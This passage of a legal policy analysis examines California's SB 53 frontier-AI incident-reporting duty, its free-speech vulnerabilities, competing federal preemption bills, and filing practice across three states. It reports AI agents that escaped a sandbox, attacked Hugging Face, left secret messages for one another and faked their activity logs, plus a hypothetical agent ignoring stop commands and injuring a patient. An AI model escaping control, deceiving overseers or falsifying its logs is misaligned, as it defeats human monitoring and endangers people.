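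Confidentiality still helps California, even though it doesn't take the report outside the First Amendment. A company that reports only to Cal OES doesn't have to criticize its own product in front of customers, and its competitors don't learn how its systems failed. The burden on speech is therefore lighter under any of the tests. The D.C. Circuit used similar reasoning in 2011, when it rejected an investment adviser's free speech objection to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission confidentially what shares it held. The court noted that the agency was the only audience. That decision isn't binding in California, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *NetChoice* is less favorable to the state.

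California also benefits from the Supreme Court's 2024 holding that a challenger seeking to strike down a whole law under the First Amendment must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A developer might persuade a judge that one unusual report would force it to express an opinion, but it would have to prove much more to end the reporting duty for everyone.

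#### "The reasons the incident qualifies"

The requirement to give "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident" is the part of the form most open to challenge. Whether it demands an opinion depends on what happened. If hackers stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, the reasons are the theft and the death, which are facts even though they may be hard to establish.

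The incident category for deceptive models requires more judgment. A developer must report when its model deceives it in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Two competent engineers could read the same logs and disagree about whether the model deceived anyone or made an odd mistake, and about how much the episode increased catastrophic risk. A challenger would compare this to the predictions SB 261 requires, and might add that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is politically contested.

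A company that reports harm from a catastrophic risk is also arguably admitting that its product helped to kill people, because harm counts as the result of such a risk only if the model materially contributed to it. In the climate ruling, the court approved of emissions reporting partly because companies didn't have to accept blame.

California has a reasonable answer to both points. Companies routinely apply legal definitions to facts when they file reports with the government. For example, a company decides whether an injury was work-related before recording it in a safety log, and nobody regards the entry as a political statement. SB 53 requires a technical judgment from the developer, whereas SB 261 raises questions about what a business ought to do. SB 53 also doesn't stop a company from writing that it is uncertain or that it disputes its responsibility.

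Cal OES could reduce the problem by letting developers tick the relevant category and list the supporting facts. In the text reproduced by CounselStack, the requirement to give reasons is one item in the list of what the agency's reporting system must include. A court that objected to that requirement could strike it and leave the duty to report, the deadlines and the factual description in place.

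#### Why the act's public documents are more exposed

The safety frameworks and risk assessment summaries that large developers must publish look more like the reports the Ninth Circuit has blocked than incident reports do. They are public, they deal with harm that may never happen, and a company must use them to explain its approach to a disputed subject. xAI, or another company that thought the danger exaggerated, could argue that California was making it describe catastrophic risk in the state's terms on its own website.

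California could defend the required documents as commercial speech, since customers and investors might well care how a developer tests its models. A company can also describe its real practices without agreeing that they are necessary, and SB 53 leaves most of the choices to the company. Still, a judge would have to decide whether a framework is more like a product description or SB 261's climate-risk report, and either outcome is possible.

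The summaries of risk from internal use of models have a different weakness: they contain predictions instead of accounts of past events. Although they go to Cal OES confidentially, as incident reports do, the predictions make them the part of SB 53 most similar to the assessments in *NetChoice*. California could point out that it is concerned with disasters, such as a model escaping control, and not with what children read. That distinction is less clear when the feared disaster is a model explaining how to make a weapon, because the harm would then come from information.

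### The best reply from challengers

A developer's best reply to California would be that a confidential incident report isn't commercial speech. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit treated emissions figures as commercial speech because investors use them, and it compared them to product warnings. Investors and customers never see an incident report, so it can't inform a transaction. If the report isn't commercial speech, neither *Zauderer* nor intermediate scrutiny clearly applies, and the 2024 cases point toward strict scrutiny.

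The developer could then argue that California has less intrusive ways to learn about disasters. The state could invite voluntary reports, which the Ninth Circuit suggested as an alternative to climate disclosures, or use subpoenas after somebody dies. The developer could also cite *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities send the names of their major donors to the attorney general. The state was supposed to keep those lists confidential but had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online, and it had rarely used them in investigations.

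The donor case is the weakest part of this reply. It concerned people's freedom to support a cause without fear of harassment, and a report about a malfunctioning model doesn't reveal anyone's beliefs. A serious leak at Cal OES would strengthen a claim about burden, but the leaked reports still wouldn't identify a cause's supporters.

The argument about strict scrutiny is better. California could answer that requiring a company to tell a regulator about a dangerous event is part of regulating the dangerous activity. Employers, for example, must report a workplace death to federal safety officials within eight hours, and it would be strange to apply strict scrutiny to that rule because customers don't read the reports. But employers also have to follow detailed safety rules, which the reports help officials enforce. SB 53 contains hardly any such rules for frontier models and relies on disclosure,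 so a challenger could say that the reporting duty regulates speech and very little else. California would then have to argue that the report supports emergency response rather than enforcement, which is at least consistent with sending it to the state's disaster agency.

Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a respectable chance of defending the duty. Preventing mass deaths is plainly a compelling interest, and a short, confidential report is hard to make much less intrusive. A subpoena is useless if the state doesn't know that anything happened. Voluntary reporting has also been fairly tested in 2026, and some companies were slow to disclose what their models had done.

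A challenger could respond to that evidence by arguing that SB 53 wouldn't have produced the missing reports either, because none of the year's known breakouts clearly met the act's definition of a critical safety incident. If the Legislature widened the definition to cover such breakouts, the law would fit the evidence better, but it might also require developers to judge how much harm an incident could have caused. That judgment is closer to the kind of opinion the Ninth Circuit has refused to let California compel.

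## What Congress has proposed to put in place of state reporting

The legal attacks on SB 53's reporting duty are fairly weak because Congress has passed so little law on AI. One sentence in a federal statute expressly barring states from requiring incident reports would change that. Challengers would not have to prove a conflict with federal policy or an injury to free speech, and California's willingness to accept an equivalent federal standard would not save its rule. Congress had not enacted such a ban by early December 2026, but its members had proposed several since spring 2025. The early proposals offered nothing in place of state reporting, while two House texts from 2026 would require developers to report to the federal government.

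### Bans without a replacement

Congress first considered a moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The original version, quoted in Hung (2026), would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems for ten years. California had not yet enacted SB 53, but the moratorium would have kept the state from enforcing that law's reporting duty until 2035. Developers would have had no federal duty to report instead.

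The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, after its supporters had offered to shorten it to five years. The vote makes senators look more united than they were. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposes a moratorium, attributes the defeat to how the drafters adapted the proposal to the Senate's budget rules. Those rules let a bill pass by a simple majority but limit it to spending and taxes, so the drafters made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Some senators who disliked that arrangement would have accepted a different one, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, promised to try again.

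Republican leaders next considered adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but they gave up in December 2025. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the idea "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a news article reposted by aggregoctt. President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws soon afterward.

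That order called for a legislative recommendation, and on March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. The framework had no legal force. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a nearly 300-page draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to stephenvantran (2026), a personal blog, the bill would impose a duty of care on AI developers and preempt state rules that conflict with the new federal standard. Preempting only conflicting rules might well leave SB 53's reporting duty in place, since a company can usually file both a state and a federal report.

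A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would instead have federal agencies help develop voluntary best practices. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that the bill would let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because voluntary best practices don't impose requirements on anyone.

### The Great American AI Act

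On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Besides rules for frontier developers, it covers subjects such as education and layoffs. The frontier rules closely follow California's SB 53, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI writes that the sponsors took some of the transparency provisions almost verbatim from that law (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

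The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains a federal incident reporting duty, which compares with California's as follows.

| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers of any revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, including affiliates |
| Unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of model weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
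| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Not listed separately |
| A model deceiving its developer | Yes, in limited circumstances | Not listed separately |
| Failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures | Not listed separately | Yes |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 15 days from discovery |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |
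| Who receives the ordinary report | Cal OES | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million per violation for each day it continues, for any covered developer |
| Who can sue | The California attorney general | The US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Expiry | None | Three years after enactment |

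The draft's penalty for a late incident report looks harsher than California's, although the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, suggests in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that the federal penalties may be less strict than the states'. It suggests this because it reads the draft as capping a continuing violation at $1 million a day. At that rate, a large developer that reported 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California could seek more than $1 million only by arguing that one late report was more than one violation.

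#### The preemption clause

The draft would bar states from adopting, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the ban as covering laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models", and the draft's findings also use "targeting". A court would apply the operative word, "regulating", which probably covers more laws because a law can regulate development without targeting it.

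The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It would not affect:

- laws of general applicability, or remedies under a state's common law
- state laws that apply to activities upon or after a model's deployment
- powers the draft itself gives to states, and state laws supporting those powers

The first exception wouldn't help California, because SB 53 applies only to companies that train frontier models. The second might.

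#### Whether SB 53's duty would survive

The sponsors expected their draft to replace SB 53. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which noted that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum also thought the clause would probably affect those laws most.

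They are probably right about most of SB 53, particularly its rules on how a company assesses a model before releasing it, but incident reporting is less certain. The draft defines "development" as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. SB 53 also requires reports about models already in use. If a released model lost control of warehouse equipment and injured a worker, California could argue that its reporting rule applied to an activity after deployment, which the draft leaves to the states.

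A model could also count as deployed quite early under the draft's preemption section, which requires only that it be "available for use". A model that the company's own engineers use every day might qualify. For the federal reporting rules, the draft instead defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how its drafters describe it. He thinks the clause would probably preempt any law that mainly regulates development in practice, or that a company could realistically obey only by changing how it develops models. A developer can file an incident report without changing its training, so the reporting duty is more likely to survive this test than most of SB 53.

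A judge might still conclude that Congress wanted only one reporting system. The federal duty would be very similar to California's, and the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted Washington State's requirement to report tanker accidents partly because the Coast Guard already had rules on the same subject. The exception for deployed models wouldn't rule out that conclusion, because it provides only that nothing "in this section" preempts such laws, and a court could find implied preemption in the draft's reporting section.

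California would therefore probably stop receiving reports of incidents during training and testing, and would have to defend its right to receive the rest. The loss would be serious, because several of the best-known breakouts of 2026 began in tests. Developers might also dislike the result, since they would have to decide whether a model had been "deployed" before they knew which governments to tell.

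In any case, the state's attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue for the federal penalties. A state suit would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. The draft also preserves state laws on handling the reported information, so the Legislature could require the state attorney general to pass reports to Cal OES.

The ban on state laws would begin when the president signed the bill, but the federal center's director would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel. Until the channel was ready, developers might not have to report ordinary incidents to anyone. The 24-hour reporting duty could apply immediately because those reports go to law enforcement.

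The federal duty and the ban would expire together. California could then presumably enforce SB 53 again, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it.

#### Whether the federal duty would pass California's test

If Congress enacted the draft's reporting duty without the ban, Cal OES would have a much better candidate for designation than any existing federal document. The duty would be binding and address catastrophic risk. Its deadlines match California's, and the required contents of reports are nearly the same. Developers below the $50 million threshold would stay under the state rule.

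The draft's list of incidents leaves out two of California's four categories, but it would still cover most of those incidents because it includes the defeat of a risk-mitigation measure. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that one of the missing categories is deception by a model. A model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring would usually have defeated such a measure, and so would a terrorist who got past a model's safeguards and used its advice to make a chemical weapon. The draft would miss incidents where the developer had no relevant safeguard to fail, but that gap is small and probably isn't enough to prevent designation.

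In other respects the federal list is much broader than California's. It would cover the theft of model weights even if no one had yet been hurt, and very probably the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

It may even be too broad. Taken literally, a "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" occurs whenever a user persuades a chatbot to answer a question it was supposed to refuse. Developers could report thousands of trivial failures, and officials might miss the serious ones.

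New York would probably reject the same federal standard, since the 15-day reporting deadline is much longer than the state's 72 hours. Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline, so it wouldn't accept the standard either, even though the draft requires independent audits of large developers twice a year.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a more focused bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (H.R. 9925). *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of the broader framework they released in June.

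The new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a better definition of a critical safety incident. It drops the vague category of failed safeguards and restores California's categories of catastrophic harm and deception by a model. It keeps the June draft's broader treatment of unauthorized access to weights and loss of control, which count even if nobody is injured. Like SB 53, the bill excludes information that is already public in a similar form from its definition of "catastrophic risk."

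The FRONTIER Act would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A summary by PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, puts the ordinary civil penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Department could also issue emergency orders to suspend a dangerous model, and disobeying one would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

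The events this bill covers would pass California's equivalence test more clearly than those in the June draft, because they include everything on the state's list and more. If the bill keeps the draft's 15-day and 24-hour deadlines, Cal OES would have very little reason to reject the reporting standard on its merits.

But SB 53's own reporting duty would be less likely to survive. BillTrack50, another legislative tracker, summarizes the bill as displacing any state law that places "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning incident reporting, audits or transparency about risk. Incident reporting is on that list, so California couldn't rely on the difference between development and deployment. The bill would preserve state authority over areas such as consumer protection and the protection of minors.

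Its best argument would depend on the meaning of "new". If the word refers to obligations that states create after the federal act, SB 53 could remain in force, and California would lose only the power to expand it. If it refers to obligations beyond the federal ones, the existing duty would be at risk too. The sponsors' stated aim of avoiding a patchwork of state rules favors the second reading, as does the purpose of creating a federal reporting duty.

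Some safety advocates still consider the bill an improvement. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, praised its "narrower preemption" and strong auditing provisions in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. Bullock had argued for a narrower ban before the bill appeared. He thought Congress could reasonably displace state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting if it created strong federal rules on the same subjects. He objected to the June draft mainly because it would also strike down laws on other subjects and block future ones.

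A narrower ban helps states that want to regulate chatbots for children, but it doesn't protect SB 53's incident reports, because they are among the subjects Congress would take over.

### The Senate negotiations

In September 2026, Thune and Cruz were negotiating a separate bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but had published no text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist involved in the talks and another person familiar with them.

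The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests.

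The reported terms include no duty to report incidents. If the final bill overrode state laws on catastrophic risk, it would probably override SB 53's reporting duty, and nothing in the reported terms would replace it. A duty to prevent disasters is valuable, but it doesn't ensure that the government learns about one that has happened, and a test before release doesn't show what a model does six months later.

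For the same reason, the reported terms would fail California's equivalence test. A duty of care includes neither a list of reportable events nor a deadline that Cal OES could compare with section 22757.13. The senators could fix this by borrowing the House bill's reporting section, and Klobuchar's insistence that developers work with government experts suggests she might be open to it. Without a text, any judgment about the Senate bill is provisional.

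### One rule or a federal minimum

Obernolte and Trahan argued in a joint article that "Risks created by AI don't stop at state lines," according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A model built in California can cause a disaster in Ohio, and it would be odd for officials in Sacramento to receive a report that officials in Washington did not. Obernolte and other supporters also warn about conflicting state rules. stephenvantran counted 1,561 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2026 as of March. Very few of them concerned incidents at frontier developers, and only three states have passed laws like SB 53.

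Companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have their own reasons to want federal rules. Filing one federal report would be simpler than reporting to several state agencies, and fewer offices would hold descriptions of how a dangerous model escaped.

The federal government is also better equipped to use the reports. Bullock points out that it has far more technical expertise and money than any state, and argues that it should build its capacity to regulate AI before a crisis. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right policy institute, uses the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June to show how companies and officials are both left uncertain without a clear statute.

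These are good arguments for a federal reporting duty but weaker ones for abolishing state duties, because the federal government can build expertise while California continues to receive a short form. The case for a ban rests mostly on duplication, which is a small burden in incident reporting.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that some industry groups also opposed the June draft, along with labor and civil society groups. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Even a company that wants one light national rule may prefer three fairly light state laws to a federal law with audits and daily penalties.

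Opponents of preemption mostly want a federal minimum that states can exceed. Forty state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject the 2025 moratorium, and 36 opposed a ban again that November. They argued that states can respond to new harms faster than Congress does. State lawmakers similarly objected to tying legislators' hands "at a moment of rapid technological transformation" in a letter of June 16, 2026, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Public Citizen complained in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* that the draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

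Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current state minimum into "a federal ceiling". That ceiling is the main reason SB 53 would be inadequate as a national standard. California wrote a modest first law that it could strengthen later. If Congress adopted the same text and barred states from going further, the country would be stuck with the law's early mistakes until Congress agreed to fix them.

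A national incident-reporting rule with California's wording, for example, would not have required anyone to report the Hugging Face attack, and no state could have added that requirement. Bullock raises a related concern about SB 53's other duties. He writes that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

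Part of this objection doesn't apply to the two House texts, because they define an incident more broadly than California does. The rest still applies, because if the definitions turned out in 2028 to omit another kind of incident, states might have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act.

A federal minimum standard could give companies much of the simplicity they want. Congress could adopt the FRONTIER Act's list of incidents with a 72-hour deadline, keep the 24-hour rule for emergencies and leave state laws alone. California and New York could then both accept that standard under their equivalence clauses, though New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois might accept it too if the federal law included suitable audits and rules on risk mitigation. The disadvantage for developers is that they would depend on three state agencies to agree, but each state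 could still withdraw its acceptance if federal enforcement collapsed.

### Congress in December 2026

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since it was referred there on the day it was introduced. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that neither main sponsor has a leadership role on that committee. Cruz said in September that the Senate Commerce Committee might hold a session to amend and vote on AI legislation, but he had already canceled one before the August recess. Nothing suggests that the Senate negotiators have since published a text.

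This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every unfinished bill expires with it. Supporters could still try to attach a ban to a bill that has to pass in December, but that approach failed a year ago, and Democrats have little reason to accept a bad deal weeks before they gain control of both houses.

Democrats won the House and Senate by wide margins in November, so Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chairmanship and Thune will no longer be majority leader. A ban with no federal replacement is now very unlikely, but the Obernolte-Trahan approach may not pass easily either. The House Democratic Commission on AI said the June draft "does not meet the enormity" of the moment, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), and its members will soon be in the majority.

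Democrats are also limited in what they can pass, because most Senate bills need 60 votes to advance and President Trump can veto any bill that passes. A federal law strict enough for Democrats would probably have to offer Republicans and the White House some preemption in return. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

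The bargain most likely to attract both parties is therefore a strong federal safety law that preempts state rules only on the subjects it covers, which would almost certainly include incident reporting. The new Congress will be friendlier to AI regulation than the old one, but it could still end California's reporting duty.

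## What to file while the law is contested

Unless a court or Congress intervenes, a frontier developer has to treat SB 53's reporting duty as binding now, and the New York and Illinois reporting duties as binding from January 1, 2027. New York's whole act takes effect that day. Illinois's law takes effect in stages, but only its safety framework and audit duties are delayed until 2028, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

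A developer that discovers an incident can work through these questions in order:

1. Is anyone still in danger? If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states allow 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
2. Does the event fit one of the four categories of critical safety incident?
3. Which states' laws cover the model?
4. Has the developer elected a designated federal standard, or does a court order protect this particular developer?
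5. When did someone at the company first know enough to start the earliest clock?

### An incident on January 4

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco has released a model that hospitals across the country use to run AI agents. At 10 a.m. on Monday, January 4, 2027, a hospital in Ohio calls to report that an agent ignored commands to stop and kept changing the settings on patients' drug pumps. An overdose injured one patient. The company confirms the report from its logs within minutes, and by 11 a.m. it has shut the agent down everywhere.

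This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so it qualifies in all three states.

| Report | Who receives it | Deadline (Pacific time) |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger, all three states | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 10 a.m. on January 5, but only if the danger continues |
| New York | The office in the Department of Financial Services | 10 a.m. on January 7 |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 10 a.m. on January 7 |
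| California | Cal OES | January 19 |

If the company couldn't shut the agent down, one call might satisfy all three emergency rules, because none of them requires the authority called to be in the state that made the rule. Police or health officials in Ohio would be the obvious choice.

No federal law in force requires developers to report this incident as an AI incident. The White House's October demand for immediate disclosure isn't legally binding, though most companies would notify the federal government anyway. Other laws may still apply. For example, a developer that sells its model in Europe may have to report the incident to the European Union's AI Office.

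The January 7 deadlines apply only if nobody at the company knew earlier. The New York and Illinois reporting periods run from the first reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so if an engineer had read the same logs on the morning of Saturday, January 2, both periods probably started then and ended on January 5. Neither law specifies whose knowledge counts, but courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work.

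#### One text for three states

The company can write one report and send it to all four offices. Each state's form asks for the same four items, and the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly defines a critical safety incident in the same words as New York's and California's laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized", while the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's as "another unique state standard". For incident reporting, the definitions are harmonized, but Wiley's description fits New York's deadline.

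The company could wait until January 19 to file a fuller report in California, but it would gain little. All three states accept amended reports, and two different accounts of one accident could be awkward to explain later.

It should write the shared text with New York's rules in mind. California and Illinois must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report to another government body, but New York's office "may consider" them, according to the text from the New York State Senate.

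A developer needs to treat the states separately when the model has no connection to New York. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, a limit that SB 53 lacks. If the agent had run on an unreleased model used only in California, the New York report would not be required. The Illinois report still would be, because the Illinois reporting section contains no similar limit. New York's form may also get longer, since its office can consider requiring further information after an incident.

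Large developers also need a current disclosure statement on file in New York and Illinois, naming their owners and contact people. This statement is separate from an incident report, but filing an incident report without a current statement on file would draw attention to the omission.

#### If nobody had been hurt

Without the injury, the company would probably have nothing to file, just as Cal OES concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The wider reporting duty that the California Governor's office proposed in November doesn't change what a developer must file on January 4.

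The agency's conclusion is open to some argument. According to Mission Local (2026), the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, which California's list covers if the episode also shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The act excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but only from the deception category, so a developer still has to report an injury that a model causes during a test. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* is too broad in reporting that the act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

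A developer that decides not to report should write down its reasons at the time. State Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the OpenAI hack even though Cal OES thought it wasn't reportable. A developer can learn little from what other companies do, because reports are confidential and no penalty suit under SB 53 seems to have become public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a legislative hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

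### If Cal OES designates a federal standard

No designation could realistically take effect by January 4. But suppose one did, and the federal standard matched California's rule except that it allowed 10 days instead of 15.

If the company had declared its intent to use the standard before January 4, it would report to the federal agency by January 14 and would not have to report to Cal OES. If it had made no declaration, the California report would still be due on January 19 despite the designation. A company that filed its declaration only on January 6, after discovering the incident, should meet both dates.

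The New York and Illinois reports would remain due on January 7 in every case, because each state makes its own designations.

### If a court blocks the duty

Suppose that on January 12 a federal judge grants xAI a preliminary injunction that stops the California attorney general from enforcing the reporting duty. The company in the example isn't xAI, so it still has to report by January 19.

The reason is *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which several trial judges had issued nationwide blocks on President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that federal courts probably have no power to issue such "universal" injunctions, and that an injunction should go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. The case concerned a federal policy, but the Court based its reasoning on the general powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789,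 so the same limit should apply to injunctions against state officials.

A developer that didn't sue might still get protection from someone else's suit. If a trade association sues for its members, courts have usually let the injunction cover those members, though a member should check the order's exact terms. A class action could protect every frontier developer, but there may be too few of them to form a class, since judges expect a class to have too many members to join the case individually. A suit by the Justice Department could have the widest effect. It would allege that California was defying federal law, and complete relief for that injury might well require the state to stop enforcing the duty against anyone.

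An appeals court's reasoning can help companies that its order doesn't cover. If the Ninth Circuit held the reporting duty unconstitutional, federal trial judges in California would have to follow that decision, and another developer could probably win its own injunction quickly. Until it had that injunction, the attorney general could sue it for penalties in state court, where judges don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on federal questions.

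None of this affects the January 7 reports. An injunction against California's attorney general doesn't bind officials in New York or Illinois.

### If a higher court reverses the injunction

Suppose the company in the example did sue. It won its injunction on January 12, did not report by January 19, and lost on appeal in June. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a state can then penalize a company for what it did while the injunction was in force.

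In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court came close to deciding whether a state can penalize a company for violating a law while a preliminary injunction blocked its enforcement. An Illinois law required anyone making a takeover offer to notify the state and the target company 20 days in advance. MITE, which wanted to buy an Illinois company, challenged the law and obtained a preliminary injunction on February 2, 1979, as FindLaw's *The Partial Birth Abortion Ban Act Part Two* recounts. It published its offer three days later, without waiting the 20 days. MITE later abandoned the purchase, but Illinois still meant to pursue penalties if the state won on appeal. The justices struck down the law, so they didn't have to decide whether the injunction was a defense.

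Justice John Paul Stevens thought a federal judge can temporarily stop a state from suing but has no general power to forgive violations of a state law that turns out to be valid. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought courts should presume that an injunction permanently protects what people do while it is in force, because otherwise a cautious company would have to obey the law anyway and the injunction would be of little use.

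An older case, *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), gives companies some further support. A laundry company faced heavy penalties if it charged more than the state allowed. The Supreme Court held that even if the rates proved lawful, the trial judge should block penalties that built up during the lawsuit, provided the company had reasonable grounds for its challenge. But Oklahoma had left the company no way to test the rates in court except by disobeying them, whereas a developer can file its report and challenge SB 53 at the same time.

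States can also address the question in advance. Texas's 2021 abortion law, for example, bars defendants from arguing that they relied on a court decision that was later overruled. SB 53 neither rules out this defense nor guarantees it. A California judge would probably be reluctant to impose a large penalty on a company that had openly relied on a court order, especially since the penalty depends on the severity of the violation. Still, Stevens's position is plausible enough that a company shouldn't count on escaping a penalty.

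The safest course is to file by January 19 with a note that the company maintains its legal objections. If the company objects to the disclosure itself, it can ask the judge to bar penalties for the period of the injunction, or ask the attorney general to promise in writing not to seek them. It should also have a finished report ready, because SB 53 doesn't restart the 15 days when an injunction ends, and the Minnesota case showed that an appeals court can change whether a law can be enforced within a month.

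Waiting is unlikely to remove the risk of a civil penalty. California generally has one year to sue for one, but that year stops running while an injunction forbids the suit.

### If Congress preempts the duty

If the president signed a ban on state incident reporting laws on January 12, effective immediately (faster than Congress would move in practice), the company would no longer have to file with Cal OES on January 19, because the duty would have ended before the deadline. But its New York and Illinois reports were due on January 7. If it skipped them, it had already violated both laws when the ban took effect.

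Whether those states could still seek penalties would depend mainly on the ban's wording. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that a statute doesn't change the legal consequences of past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, so a ban that only forbade states to "require" reports would probably leave the January 7 violations punishable.

A ban on "enforcing" state laws is different because a penalty suit filed after the ban takes effect is enforcement, even if the violation came earlier. In *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out the trespass convictions of civil rights protesters who had held sit-ins at segregated lunch counters before the Civil Rights Act passed. Their appeals were still pending when the act forbade punishing people for seeking the service it guaranteed. The House draft of June 2026 would bar states from enforcing the laws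 it covers, so it would probably stop suits over earlier violations too. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the act whether liability for past violations survives.

If a final court ruling held that the duty was invalid from the beginning, a company couldn't owe a penalty for an earlier failure to report, because it would have had no valid state duty to violate.

### Common mistakes

A company still has to report incidents to the state unless a court order protects it or a federal statute displaces the duty. The most basic error is to treat the December 2025 executive order as a defense, usually in an incident policy that describes state reporting as "paused" or "under federal review". The policy should instead identify the court order or statute that the company is relying on.

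Companies may also mistakenly count a voluntary federal commitment as compliance before Cal OES has designated anything. The warning sign is a compliance chart that marks California as satisfied by the White House accord or an agreement with a federal testing agency but lists no California regulation or declaration of intent.

A federal report doesn't reach California automatically either, because SB 53 creates no channel for federal agencies to pass reports to the state. A company that assumed its federal report would reach the state will have a federal acknowledgment in its files but nothing from Cal OES.

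Another mistake is to apply California's 15-day deadline everywhere. One sign of it is an incident log that records when lawyers confirmed an incident but not when engineers first had good reason to believe it had happened. By the time the lawyers confirm it, the New York and Illinois deadlines may have passed.
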